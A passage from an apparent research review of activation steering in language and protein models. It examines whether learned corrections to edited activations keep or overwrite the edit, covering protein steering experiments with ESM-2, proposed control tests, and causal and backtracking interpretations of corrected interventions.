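The learned distance gave more natural outputs when there were few possible answers and less natural ones when there were many. At the end of the path, it also gave the target answer a higher probability on every task. Part of its advantage may come from replacing the whole activation, since the other two methods replaced only the 64-dimensional component.

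In this rerun, the labelled curve did no better overall than the straight line, which conflicts with the earlier 2.8-fold improvement. One likely reason is that neither method steered well, and outputs that hardly change stay natural. On weekdays, the target was the model's top answer at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs. The rerun also used the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The benefit of a curve may therefore depend quite heavily on how one inserts its points into the network.

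### Limiting the strength

*In-Distribution Steering* keeps the usual difference-in-means vector v and chooses a separate strength for each activation. It picks the largest α for which

d(PCA(h + αv)) ≤ d₀.₉₅

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance to the target class, and d₀.₉₅ is the method's 95th-percentile limit. Finding α only requires solving a quadratic equation.

In an example with two standardised dimensions, the target distribution is centred on the origin and the limit is 2. If h is (−5, 1) and v is (1, 0), the method sets α to 6.7 and moves the activation to (1.7, 1). This is on the far edge of the allowed region, because the method uses the largest permitted strength rather than the one that gives the most typical result. The same formula also moves an activation at the centre to the edge.

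If h is (−5, 3) instead, the steering line never comes closer to the origin than 3. The method then uses the strength that brings the activation closest to the origin, here α = 5, but the activation still ends outside the region. By contrast, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares each prompt with a reference set, weakens steering for unusual prompts, and switches it off for prompts more unusual than every reference example.

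The distance check also covers only the part of the activation that the PCA keeps, which is about 40% of the variance. Steering worked best when the PCA kept between 30% and 42%. Adding αv also changes the rest of the activation, and nothing limits how unnatural that part becomes.

The experiments compared this method with two fixed strengths and with MERA, which sets the strength from a linear classifier. The steering score is the share of initially wrong answers that steering corrected, or, if steering made things worse, minus the share of right answers it spoiled. These are averages over six models and three open-ended tasks:

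| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The method corrected many more answers than the fixed strengths did, with a small rise in perplexity. But it also steered more strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over layers and token positions was 1.5 to 4 times that of fixed strength 1. The difference in strength was smallest on the refusal task, where the two methods scored almost the same (0.92 and 0.93). A fixed strength equal to the method's average would be a better comparison. In a separate test, loosening the distance limit slightly improved steering, so the limit probably didn't cause the higher scores, though it may help keep the text coherent.

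### Corrections the model makes itself

Language models seem to correct some edits without any help. In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues reported that natural activations lie in basins, regions where later layers bring nearby activations closer together. To find a basin, they rotate an activation x towards a direction u, at right angles to x and of length 1, while keeping its length fixed:

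γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1. They pass every point on this circle through a few layers and measure how fast the output changes with the angle θ. A basin is a range of angles where the output changes slowly, and the boundary between two basins is a peak in the rate of change. Varying only the angle is reasonable because Aparin and Gaintseva found that simple classifiers could detect concepts from an activation's direction about as well as from the full activation, but hardly at all from its length.

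Circles through two natural activations usually crossed such a peak, whereas pairs of synthetic activations with similar statistics usually shared a basin. The height of the peak distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.996. As synthetic activations passed through further layers, their length also began to grow more like that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving synthetic activations into more natural regions.

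This built-in correction can also undo an edit. Later layers tend to shrink an edit that stays within a basin and pass on one that crosses into another. This resembles a denoiser rounding a noisy variable to the nearer of its two possible values, except that the studied network itself does the rounding. A weak edit with no effect is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the edited direction.

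The correction may treat some directions differently from others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which a late layer began to respond strongly. They modelled the response to a change v as a function of

Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p

where the fᵢ are directions and the wᵢ are their sensitivities. If p is 2, the model gives no special treatment to single directions over mixtures of them. If p is larger, a mixture has to be stronger than a single direction to get the same response.

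For difference-in-means directions, p was about 2.3 across six models, while for random and PCA directions it was about 2. Edits along a single meaningful direction therefore seem to affect the model slightly more easily than edits that mix several. With two equally sensitive directions and p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect.

Finlayson and colleagues used the basins to choose a steering strength. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the difference between average activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia pages. For each token, they set the strength so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the next basin in the steering direction. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, which often meant the output was already Chinese, they did not steer. If they found no other basin, which happened in under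 0.5% of cases, they used a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 examples.

The table shows what share of the most likely next tokens are in each script, measured on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other pages | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other pages |
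|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Tuned, same for every token | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Landing in the next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Tuning a single strength also achieves most of the improvement over untuned steering. Landing in a basin reduced non-Chinese tokens by a further 19% on other web pages and 6% on Wikipedia. It needs almost no tuning data, but finding the basin requires running several layers at many angles for every token.

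These scores don't show whether steering preserved the meaning, because any Chinese character counts as a success, even if it makes no sense in the sentence. An activation that lands in a basin isn't necessarily natural either, since the synthetic activations were in basins too.

### What has to be known in advance

Each method requires information that a denoiser such as GLP does not, and each leaves some part of the result unchecked.

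| Method | Required in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| CL loss | the variables, and natural activations with the desired values | which of several correlated values the network uses |
| Manifold steering | labelled answers and their order | what else the prompt put in the replaced component |
| Riemannian variant | a list of possible answers | what else the prompt put in the whole activation |
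| In-Distribution Steering | examples with and without the behaviour | the part of the activation outside the PCA |
| Landing in a basin | a steering direction | whether the output keeps its meaning |

In return, the target is explicit, so a researcher can check whether h_CL has the intended values, or whether the curve passes through Tuesday on the way to Wednesday. GLP has no such target, and a text-conditioned flow has only a description. But nobody has yet tested manifold steering on refusal or sycophancy, which have no obvious order like the days of the week. The CL loss is also limited in interpretability research, because a researcher who doesn't yet know which variables a network represents cannot define h_CL, and finding those variables is often the purpose of the edit.

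## Testing whether a correction keeps the edit or replaces it

GLP has no explicit target, so only an experiment can show whether it kept an edit. The most direct evidence comes from Hinjos and Urcelay, who steered ESM-2, a language model for proteins. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and each position in the chain is called a residue. ESM-2 predicts hidden residues from the visible ones. Proteins are convenient for testing whether an edit survived because simple formulas can score a finished sequence, so nobody has to judge whether a text sounds evil or cheerful.

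### Steering a protein

The experiments used a version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters and a GLP with 80 million. Hinjos and Urcelay steered three properties: hydrophobicity (how strongly the residues repel water), electric charge per residue, and an index of instability. For each property, the steering vector was the mean activation of the highest-scoring quarter of proteins minus that of the lowest-scoring quarter. They steered 40 low-scoring proteins up and 40 high-scoring ones down, using this loop:

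1. Mask a random 10% of the residues and run ESM-2.
2. At layer 4, add the steering vector to the activation at each masked position, then rescale the result to the activation's original length.
3. In the corrected arm only, mix in noise up to t = 0.7 and denoise in 20 steps.
4. Run ESM-2 again with the new activations in place, and draw an amino acid for each masked position from its predictions.
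5. Repeat until there have been 30 rounds.

The two arms differ only in the third step. By the end, the loop has redrawn about 96% of the residues at least once.

Hinjos and Urcelay's main measure is the divergence, which is the effect of steering up minus the effect of steering down. At a strength of 0.257, where the added vector is about a quarter as long as an average activation, the divergence in hydrophobicity was 0.077 without correction and 1.581 with it. The table gives the divergence without and then with correction, in standard deviations of each property among natural proteins.

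| Strength | Hydrophobicity | Charge | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.01 → 1.21 | −0.12 → 0.67 | 0.28 → 0.75 |
| 0.257 | 0.17 → 3.46 | 0.92 → 3.60 | 0.34 → 1.59 |
| 0.642 | 3.07 → 7.41 | 7.17 → 9.34 | 1.08 → 4.13 |

Correction made steering more effective on every property. The gain at the lowest strength in the table, 0.064, is the most surprising, because in language models GLP helped mainly when the steering vector was at least as long as the activation. A strength of 0.064 turns an activation of average length by less than 4 degrees. An edit this small can hardly have made the activation much less natural, so restoring naturalness is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

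Hinjos and Urcelay also tested the correction on single activations, without the loop. Steering at the highest strength raised GLP's diffusion loss from 0.869 to 1.743, and one correction reduced it to 0.944, removing 91% of the increase. This is good evidence that the corrected activation is typical by GLP's own standard. But replacing the edited activation with a random natural one would give an even lower average loss, about 0.869.

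### What the correction adds without an edit

The study also ran both arms at strength 0, which measures zero-dose drift. These are the changes in hydrophobicity:

| Starting proteins | Uncorrected | Corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hydrophobicity | +0.347 | +1.145 | +0.798 |
| High hydrophobicity | −0.282 | +0.536 | +0.818 |

Without correction, both sets moved towards the average, as expected from redrawing most of each sequence. With correction, both became more hydrophobic. The correction added about 0.8, or 1.77 standard deviations, from either starting point. This is about as much as steering at strength 0.257 achieved in each direction, if we split the divergence of 3.46 evenly.

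The drift came from a change in which amino acids the loop drew. In the runs for all three properties, which used different proteins, correction raised the share of leucine by about 6 percentage points and that of valine by 4 to 6. It lowered the share of each of the four main charged amino acids by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Two of these are positive and two are negative, and their losses nearly cancelled, so net charge drifted by only −0.20 standard deviations. Measuring charge alone would therefore have suggested that correction caused almost no drift.

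A mismatch between GLP's training data and its inputs may have caused some of this. Hinjos and Urcelay collected the training activations by running ESM-2 on protein sequences, and they mention no masking at that stage. If there was none, GLP was trained only on activations from visible residues, but in the loop it receives activations from masked positions, where the amino acid is still undecided. The correction could then turn such an activation into one typical of a particular amino acid, and later layers might carry that change through to the output. GLP would in effect be selecting amino acids without any information about the rest of the protein, and a slight edit could be enough to change which one it selects. This would explain both the drift and the strong effect of weak edits. Repeating the experiment with a GLP trained on masked positions would test this hypothesis.

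### What subtracting the two directions removes

The divergence is the difference between the results of steering up and steering down, so a constant bias cancels out. If steering changes hydrophobicity by e in the intended direction and the correction always adds b, steering up gives b + e, steering down gives b − e, and the divergence is 2e. The drift of 0.8 was nearly the same from both starting sets, so it contributes almost nothing to the divergence.

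A bias that depends on the edit does not cancel. If the correction adds g when the edit points up and subtracts g when it points down, the divergence is 2e + 2g, and we cannot tell from this total how much of the effect comes from the edit and how much from the correction. Denoising can easily behave this way. In the earlier example of a variable that is always −2 or +2, an edit of 3 takes it from −2 to +1, and the correction usually moves it the rest of the way to +2.

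The movement towards the average does not cancel either, because it raises the low set and lowers the high set. But it is almost equal in the two arms. At strength 0, the changes in the low and high sets differ by 0.63 without correction and 0.61 with it, so the movement cannot explain why the corrected arm has a larger divergence. A cleaner design would steer the same proteins in both directions.

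### How a smaller edit can have a larger effect

If activations were Gaussian, denoising at t = 0.7 would keep only 39% of an edit along a direction with natural variance 1. The corrected edit could still affect the output more than the uncorrected one, because the effect depends on which directions the later layers use as well as on the edit's size.

In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.9, denoising at t = 0.5 turned an edit of (2, 0) into (1.11, 0.51) on average, so its length fell by 39%, from 2 to 1.22. If the output equals the first variable plus three times the second, the edit's effect on the output still rises by 32%, from 2 to 2.64, because the correction also moved the second variable, which the original edit had left unchanged.

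A more favourable explanation is that the edit's side effects suppressed the intended change in later layers until the correction removed them. Both explanations predict a larger divergence, so we need to look at other variables to tell them apart.

### Helices and strands

In a second set of experiments, Hinjos and Urcelay used a sparse autoencoder for ESM-2 and set one of its features to a fixed value, called a clamp, to produce a chosen structure. They started from short random sequences, redrew every residue in each of 100 independent rounds, and kept the round with the highest value of the feature. The correction used t = 0.5. A clamp of 1 is about the highest value these features reach on real proteins. The table gives the share of residues that formed the target structure, according to the structure-prediction model ESMFold.

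| Clamp | Helix, uncorrected | Helix, corrected | Strand, uncorrected | Strand, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.110 | 0.060 |

Hinjos and Urcelay describe helix as the clear success. The corrected runs have more helix than the uncorrected runs at every clamp value, but nearly all of it was there before any clamping. Clamping to 1 added 0.19 without correction and only 0.01 with it. Some of the 0.19 may come from selection, because the clamped runs kept the best of 100 rounds while the unclamped runs kept the last. The corrected runs may also have been close to a ceiling. Even so, the result looks much more like zero-dose drift, the change that correction causes without any edit, than like a better edit.

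For the beta strand, a stretched-out segment that pairs with others to form a sheet, the correction came closer to overwriting the edit. At the strongest clamp, the corrected arm produced about half as much strand as the uncorrected one. ESMFold's confidence score was still higher for the corrected structures (57.5 against 50.9 out of 100), so judging by plausibility alone would have favored the correction despite this loss.

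The drift towards helices probably also affected a third target, the coiled coil, in which two or more helices wind around each other. At the strongest clamp, the detection software found coiled coils in 33% of corrected sequences and 6% of uncorrected ones, but inspection showed that it had been counting long single helices as coiled coils.

### What remains after decoding

The corrected activations were typical when GLP produced them, but when Hinjos and Urcelay ran ESM-2 on the finished sequences, the corrected arm's activations were no more typical than the uncorrected arm's. ESM-2 computes these new activations from the amino acids, so the correction affects them only through the amino acids it led to. In the earlier terms, they are reachable but not typical.

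Correcting each position separately probably contributes to this. A protein made almost entirely of hydrophobic residues is abnormal even though each residue is normal on its own. At the highest strength, the divergence in hydrophobicity was 7.41 standard deviations, so many of the finished proteins must have been highly unusual even though GLP had made each inserted activation typical.

The loop itself damaged the proteins too. ESMFold's confidence in the overall fold (from 0 to 1) averaged between 0.369 and 0.650 for the six starting sets. After the loop, with no steering and no correction, it was between 0.227 and 0.315. Adding steering or correction hardly changed this. A gentler decoder that made only 50 substitutions kept confidence at 0.409, against 0.293 for the loop, but the steering effect on hydrophobicity fell from 3.99 to 0.51. So the poor folding is not evidence against GLP,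 but it limits what the method can be used for.

### Five tests for overwriting

The protein study suggests tests that could show whether a correction preserved an edit or replaced it. The table lists these tests and shows which ones were used in each of three studies of learned activation models.

| Test | Sign of overwriting | Hinjos and Urcelay | Luo and colleagues | *UniSteer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
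| No edit | the target changes anyway | yes | prediction loss only | only as a text classifier |
| Random edit of equal size | the target changes as much as with the real edit | no | no | no |
| Target and other variables, before and after correction | the target change shrinks, or other variables move | outputs only | outputs only | outputs only |
| Matched real prompts | the result is no closer to its own match than to other prompts | no | no | no |
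| Several noise levels | the edit's effect falls while the raw score stays high | no | no | no |

### Runs with no edit and with a random edit

Let r be any measurement, such as hydrophobicity or the sentiment of a text. The effect of a corrected edit is

r(P(h + δ)) − r(P(h))

with the same random noise in both corrections, so that the drift cancels.

Luo and colleagues measured a rise in prediction loss, but that doesn't show the direction of the drift. Their steering experiments had no corrected run at strength 0, so we don't know whether GLP makes unsteered text slightly more positive or slightly more evil. *UniSteer* ran activations to a higher noise level and back under a single description, but only to classify texts.

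Researchers need the same baseline when they discard unnatural results instead of correcting them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, steered a larger ESM-2 towards solubility and kept only the sequences whose activations passed a typicality test. In one experiment, this filter raised the average predicted solubility of steered sequences from 0.404 to 0.491, but it also raised that of unsteered sequences from 0.514 to 0.611. The filter accounts for the apparent improvement, and steering had lowered predicted solubility.

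A run with no edit can miss a bias that appears only when the correction receives an unusual input. A random edit the same size as the steering edit tests for this. If corrected random edits change the target as much as the steering vector does, the change comes from the disturbance and the correction rather than from the chosen direction. In the protein study, steering up and down with equal strength had opposite effects, which rules out the simplest form of this bias but doesn't show how edits in other directions would have changed the target.

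Some steering studies that apply no correction have used random controls. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), difference-in-means vectors changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average. Three kinds of control had effects near zero: random directions of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the difference-in-means vectors did. But a random edit can also have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the steered outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths, so random edits should also be compared with a run without any edit.

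Equal length is a rather weak match, because later layers are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match edits by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. They measure this by the KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. For a small edit of strength c along v, it is about

½c² vᵀFv

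where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction.

The test also depends on how the random directions are drawn. *SteerCheck* tested an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B and measured an effect of 4.23. For each of three ways of drawing random directions, the table shows the effect that 95% of the random edits stayed below.

| Random directions | 95% stayed below | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
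|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the whole space | 2.35 | 0% |
| Drawn from the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 8% |
| Built from the same pairs of examples with random signs | 4.12 | 25% |

Directions of the last kind are the hardest to beat, partly because many of them resemble the real vector. All four that had a larger effect than the real vector had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8.

Correction makes it even harder to match a random edit to a steering edit. Denoising removes more of an edit in directions with low natural variance, and a random direction drawn from the whole space will usually lie more in those directions than a steering vector does. If the corrected random edit has no effect, denoising may have removed most of it. Researchers should also report the size of both edits after correction, or draw the random directions from the principal components.

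### Measuring the target and everything else

To see what the correction did to the activation, one can train simple linear readouts on natural activations, one for the target variable and several for variables that should stay fixed. The share of the intended change that remains is

[r(P(h + δ)) − r(P(h))] / [r(h + δ) − r(h)]

In the example with two correlated variables, this share is 0.56 for the target, and the other variable moves by about half a standard deviation. The correction removed part of the edit if the share is well below 1, and added to the target if the share is above 1, as g did in the divergence.

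None of the three studies measured this. Hinjos and Urcelay scored finished sequences and reported changes in individual amino acids only for runs without steering. The language-model studies scored finished texts, although the AxBench scores in *UniSteer* include relevance to the prompt.

Measuring only the target property can be badly misleading. As Zhang and colleagues increased steering strength on one set of proteins, predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but ESMFold's confidence score fell from 0.66 to 0.32. In an extreme case, steering produced a chain of only the amino acid glycine, which the classifier gave a 99% chance of being soluble.

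Typicality scores, read in the usual way, did not reliably expose the failure either. The steered proteins' activations moved towards the mean. Their average squared Mahalanobis distance was 642, compared with 1,226 for unsteered proteins and 604 for random amino-acid sequences. A rule that rejects only large distances would have accepted the failures. Zhang and colleagues also trained a GLP and found that proteins with a lower Mahalanobis distance tended to have a higher likelihood under it (rank correlation 0.82). It therefore tended to rate the collapsed proteins as more probable than the intact ones.

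Linear readouts also have a weakness, since later layers may not use the activation the way the readout does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, avoided this with a behavioural test. They trained a language model to track a state through a sequence of moves and write down each intermediate state. Then they edited the activation at one written state to represent a different state, without changing the written text.

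If the model uses the edited state, its next answer should be the result of applying the next move to that state. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

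Nobody seems to have tried this test on corrected edits, but it would suit them well. If a correction replaced the edited state with another typical state, the next answer would usually be wrong, even if the activation looked perfectly natural.

### Comparing with matched real prompts

Sometimes there is a real prompt that differs from the original only in the variable the edit changes, as the Eiffel Tower prompt does from the Colosseum prompt. The test compares the distance from P(h + δ) to this prompt's activation, h*, with the distances to activations from other prompts that have the same target value. If the correction kept the rest of the original prompt's content, P(h + δ) should be closer to h* than to the others. If it is equally close to all of them, the correction has replaced that content with something typical of the target value.

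Shih and colleagues made this kind of comparison for steering without correction. Their prompts contained ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. In half the prompts, they shuffled the answers among the examples, which obscured the task. They tried to restore the right answer by editing the last token's activation on the shuffled prompt. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the improvement from copying that token's activations from the matching unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and all later layers.

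| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the matching correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at its usual length | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At its usual length, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the median difference between matching prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Recreating the natural activation at that position had almost no effect by itself, so steering worked in some other way.

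In these two cases, a correction that returned exactly the matching natural activation would have passed every test of naturalness but removed nearly all of the steering effect. To keep the effect, a correction would have had to leave the activation quite different from its match. An evaluation should therefore report both the distance to h* and the effect on the output, because a correction can do well on one and badly on the other. The experiment covers only one task and one layer per model, so the conflict may be less severe elsewhere.

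### Varying the noise level

Denoising returns h + δ unchanged at t = 0 and a random natural activation at t = 1. Sweeping t between these values shows what is lost as the correction makes activations more typical. If the correction preserves the edit, typicality should recover over some range of t while the difference between the edited and unedited runs stays roughly constant. If it overwrites the edit, that difference shrinks, although drift may keep the raw score high.

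Hinjos and Urcelay, Luo and colleagues and *UniSteer* each report steering results at only one noise level per task.

The protein results make such a sweep especially worthwhile. At a strength of 0.257, the divergence in hydrophobicity rose from 0.077 without correction (t = 0) to 1.581 at t = 0.7. It must return to zero at t = 1, so it peaks somewhere between t = 0 and t = 1. Measuring the activations at intermediate values of t would help explain the rise. If the share of the edit that remains falls with t while the output changes more, later layers are responding more strongly to a smaller edit, or to other variables that the correction has moved. If the share rises above 1, the denoiser is adding hydrophobicity that the edit did not contain.

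## What a corrected edit can show about a model's mechanism

A correction can keep an edit intact and still leave it unclear what the experiment has established. The case for using corrected edits to study mechanisms runs roughly as follows:

1. Claims about a network's mechanism concern how it works on ordinary inputs.
2. An edit that produces an unnatural activation may trigger a mechanism that ordinary inputs never trigger.
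3. Correcting the activation prevents this.
4. Corrected edits are therefore better evidence about the mechanism than uncorrected ones.

Most interpretability research does aim to explain ordinary operation, and hidden pathways show that unnatural activations can trigger other mechanisms. Grant and colleagues point out that some patching experiments multiply feature values by up to 15, so this concern applies in practice. The rest of the argument is weaker, because a correction can make an activation natural without removing the misleading mechanism, and can introduce new changes that affect the output.

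### Changing more than the intended variable

An uncorrected edit sets the activation to h + δ, so any change in the output is an effect of δ. After correction, the later layers receive

P(h + δ) = h + δ + [P(h + δ) − (h + δ)]

The term in brackets is a second edit, so the output may have changed because of δ, the second edit or both. In the railway example, resampling could therefore lead a researcher to attribute an effect of enthusiasm to sentiment.

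*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual about a network as the output it would have produced with one variable set to a new value and all other external factors held fixed. An intervention that changes other variables along with its target is called fat-handed. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) models this as an action that always changes the target and changes each of its neighbours with some probability, so some trials still change the target alone. Correcting an edited activation is worse in one respect, because it tends to change the other variables in the way they usually change with the target.

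*Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) shows why this matters with a case in which a hidden factor affects both a treatment and its outcome. If intervening on the treatment also shifts the outcome by as much as the hidden factor usually does, the experiment gives the same result as observation, so a causal diagram that leaves out the hidden factor passes the test.

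An ideal conditional sampler has this effect by design. Let ψ stand for the later layers and h̃ for an activation drawn from p(h | sentiment = 2). Then

average of ψ(h̃) = average of ψ(h) over ordinary prompts with sentiment 2

A researcher could have obtained this number by running ordinary prompts without edits. The equation assumes that the output depends only on the edited activation. In a language model, other token positions still carry information from the original prompt, so the experiment keeps some value as an intervention.

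The paper's remedy is to record the value the treatment would have had without the intervention. If nothing else links the treatment to the outcome, that value should make no difference once the treatment is fixed. This is easy to check for activation edits because the original value is known. Suppose that later layers respond only to enthusiasm, and a researcher sets sentiment to 2 on many prompts without correcting the result. The output will still vary with each prompt's original sentiment, because enthusiasm does, which shows that sentiment is not the only link to the output. Resampling removes this evidence because enthusiasm then averages 1.8 on every prompt, regardless of its original sentiment.

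The effect also depends on how one changes the variable. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), someone persuades a household not to start its dishwasher, which reduces the household's electricity consumption for that hour. The effect on later consumption depends on whether the residents wash up by hand or run the machine later. Similarly, GLP and a conditional sampler can both raise sentiment but differ in what else they change, so a reported effect is the combined effect of the edit and the correction.

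### Counterfactuals that change the causes

A corrected edit can be interpreted more favourably as a way to answer a different question. We can imagine that an event had gone differently by supposing either that something forced it to change or that its causes were different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises the second approach, which keeps the causal laws and changes the background conditions, preferably by as little as possible.

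In their example, three variables depend on each other and on independent background conditions U, which are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background conditions must be 1, 1 and −1. The table shows what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3.

| Interpretation | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Something forced Y to be 3 | 1 | 3 |
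| U_Y was different | 1 | 3 |
| U_X was different | 2 | 4 |
| Both differed equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Average over all cases with Y = 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Forcing Y up by 1 raises Z by 1, which is Y's own effect on Z. If Y instead rises by 1 because U_X changed, Z rises by 2, and half of that rise comes directly from X. The last row also doesn't use what we can infer about U_Z from the observation.

An uncorrected edit resembles the first row. A sampler that conditions only on the target value resembles the last row, and one that also preserves context comes closer to the rows in between. The comparison is only an analogy, because a correction changes the activation, not the prompt.

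*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) changes a neuron in a simple feedforward network by backtracking to the input. It changes the input and runs the unchanged network on the result, so every activation is one that some input produces. The paper avoids direct interventions on single neurons because they show a causal link to every downstream neuron, which only reproduces the network's architecture. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is to run a matched prompt, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

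However, backtracking has a serious limitation for research on mechanisms. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models give the same backtracking counterfactuals whenever they produce the same values from the same background conditions. For example, Y might copy X, X might copy Y, or both might copy a background variable U. X and Y both equal U in all three cases, so no backtracking counterfactual can distinguish them. Forcing X to a new value can identify the first case, because Y changes only in that case.

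It seems to follow that the more closely a correction imitates true backtracking, the less it can show about which internal variables affect which others. Such a correction can still show where the information is, as patching a whole activation does.

### Backtracking only as far as necessary

*Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise. In its example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. To ask what would have happened if Tom had stayed upright, it is more natural to suppose that the bus slowed gradually than to keep the sudden braking and force Tom to stand, because the data may contain no such case.

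Their method takes a requested value for a variable A and solves

minimise D(v, v*) subject to A* = requested value and g(v*) > ε

Here v contains the actual values of A and its causes, and v* contains their new values. D measures the distance between the two, and g measures how natural the new values are. The method then intervenes on A and on any causes that had to change.

Unlike GLP, a correction built on this principle would hold the intended value fixed and change other variables only as much as naturalness required. In the railway example, if we count enthusiasm as natural when it is within two standard deviations of its expected value, it would have to rise from 0 to only 0.93, compared with an average of 1.8 under resampling. The researcher would also know which variables had changed and could attribute the effect to all of them together.

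One of the reasons Hao and colleagues give for naturalness does not apply here. They work with causal models learned from data, whose predictions about unrealistic situations are often wrong. An interpretability researcher has the network itself and can compute its exact response to any activation. The response to an unnatural activation is therefore a fact about the network, even if it is weak evidence of how the network ordinarily operates.

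Someone still has to choose how much backtracking to allow. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that the choice of which variables to hold fixed can smoothly vary this amount, from allowing backtracking to forbidding it. Conditional resampling requires the same choice.

### Variables that never vary separately

A defender of correction can reply that some variables have no isolated effect to measure. If sentiment and enthusiasm always rose and fell together, the network would never process one without the other, and the effect of sentiment alone in ordinary operation would be undefined. Backtracking leads to the same conclusion, because if the causal laws make Y equal to X, no background conditions can produce Y = 3 and X = 1.

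*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a rule that would support this reply. The rule is that researchers should study a variable's effect on an outcome only if well-defined interventions on that variable exist. By that rule, a researcher should perhaps treat sentiment and enthusiasm as one variable.

This reply seems right for claims about ordinary operation if the variables always vary together. But it supports attributing the effect to the pair, not to δ. It also doesn't cover claims about what the weights compute, such as which of two identical values a later layer uses.

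In practice, most variables are only correlated, so a smaller edit may be enough to separate them. With a correlation of 0.9, sentiment varies with a standard deviation of 0.44 at any level of enthusiasm. An edit of about that size can change sentiment alone and remain natural. Its effect will be harder to measure than the effect of an edit of 2, but averaging over many prompts may help, and there is no correction to confound the result.

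### The dispute over dormant directions

Whether a correction removes a misleading mechanism depends on how the mechanism works. Makelov and colleagues describe a misleading patch in a toy network that combines two kinds of direction. A direction is *causally disconnected* if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. It is *dormant* if patching in values from ordinary inputs has almost no effect on the output, but some other value would change it.

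Wu and colleagues object that this may be a legitimate part of the computation. They point out that the toy network, which outputs 2h₂ + h₃, can be described as computing x − x + x. We can see this by rewriting the output as

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On ordinary inputs the hidden values are (x, 0, x), so each of the three terms has size x. The supposedly misleading patch changes only the first term, which is one of two positive copies of the input. This description and the original one, in which h₃ alone carries the signal, fit every ordinary input equally well.

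Makelov and colleagues accept that pairs of cancelling signals could exist, but they find it implausible that such pairs exist in every layer with a misleading direction. Their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer has one when it lies between two components that pass a feature from one to the other. In a real transformer, the alternative description would also have to combine activations from different components, which makes it less natural than in the toy network but doesn't rule it out.

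Wu and colleagues also say that research should focus on variation among natural activations, and that patching stays within this variation by construction. That is true of patching a whole activation, but even the genuine patch in the toy network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce. Their argument therefore supports the aim of correction more than it supports uncorrected patches.

The two papers also disagree about how to interpret the 46.7% reduction in GPT-2's preference for the correct name. Wu and colleagues note that a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% on this measure. However, the model's average preference was about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect.

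The papers agree more about where the information is. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that changed 74.8% of answers, and 63.1% after they removed its null-space part. Their MLP direction changed 4.2% of answers, and 0.2% after the same removal. Wu and colleagues got success rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The papers disagree mainly about what a partial effect in the MLP means.

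### Parasite features

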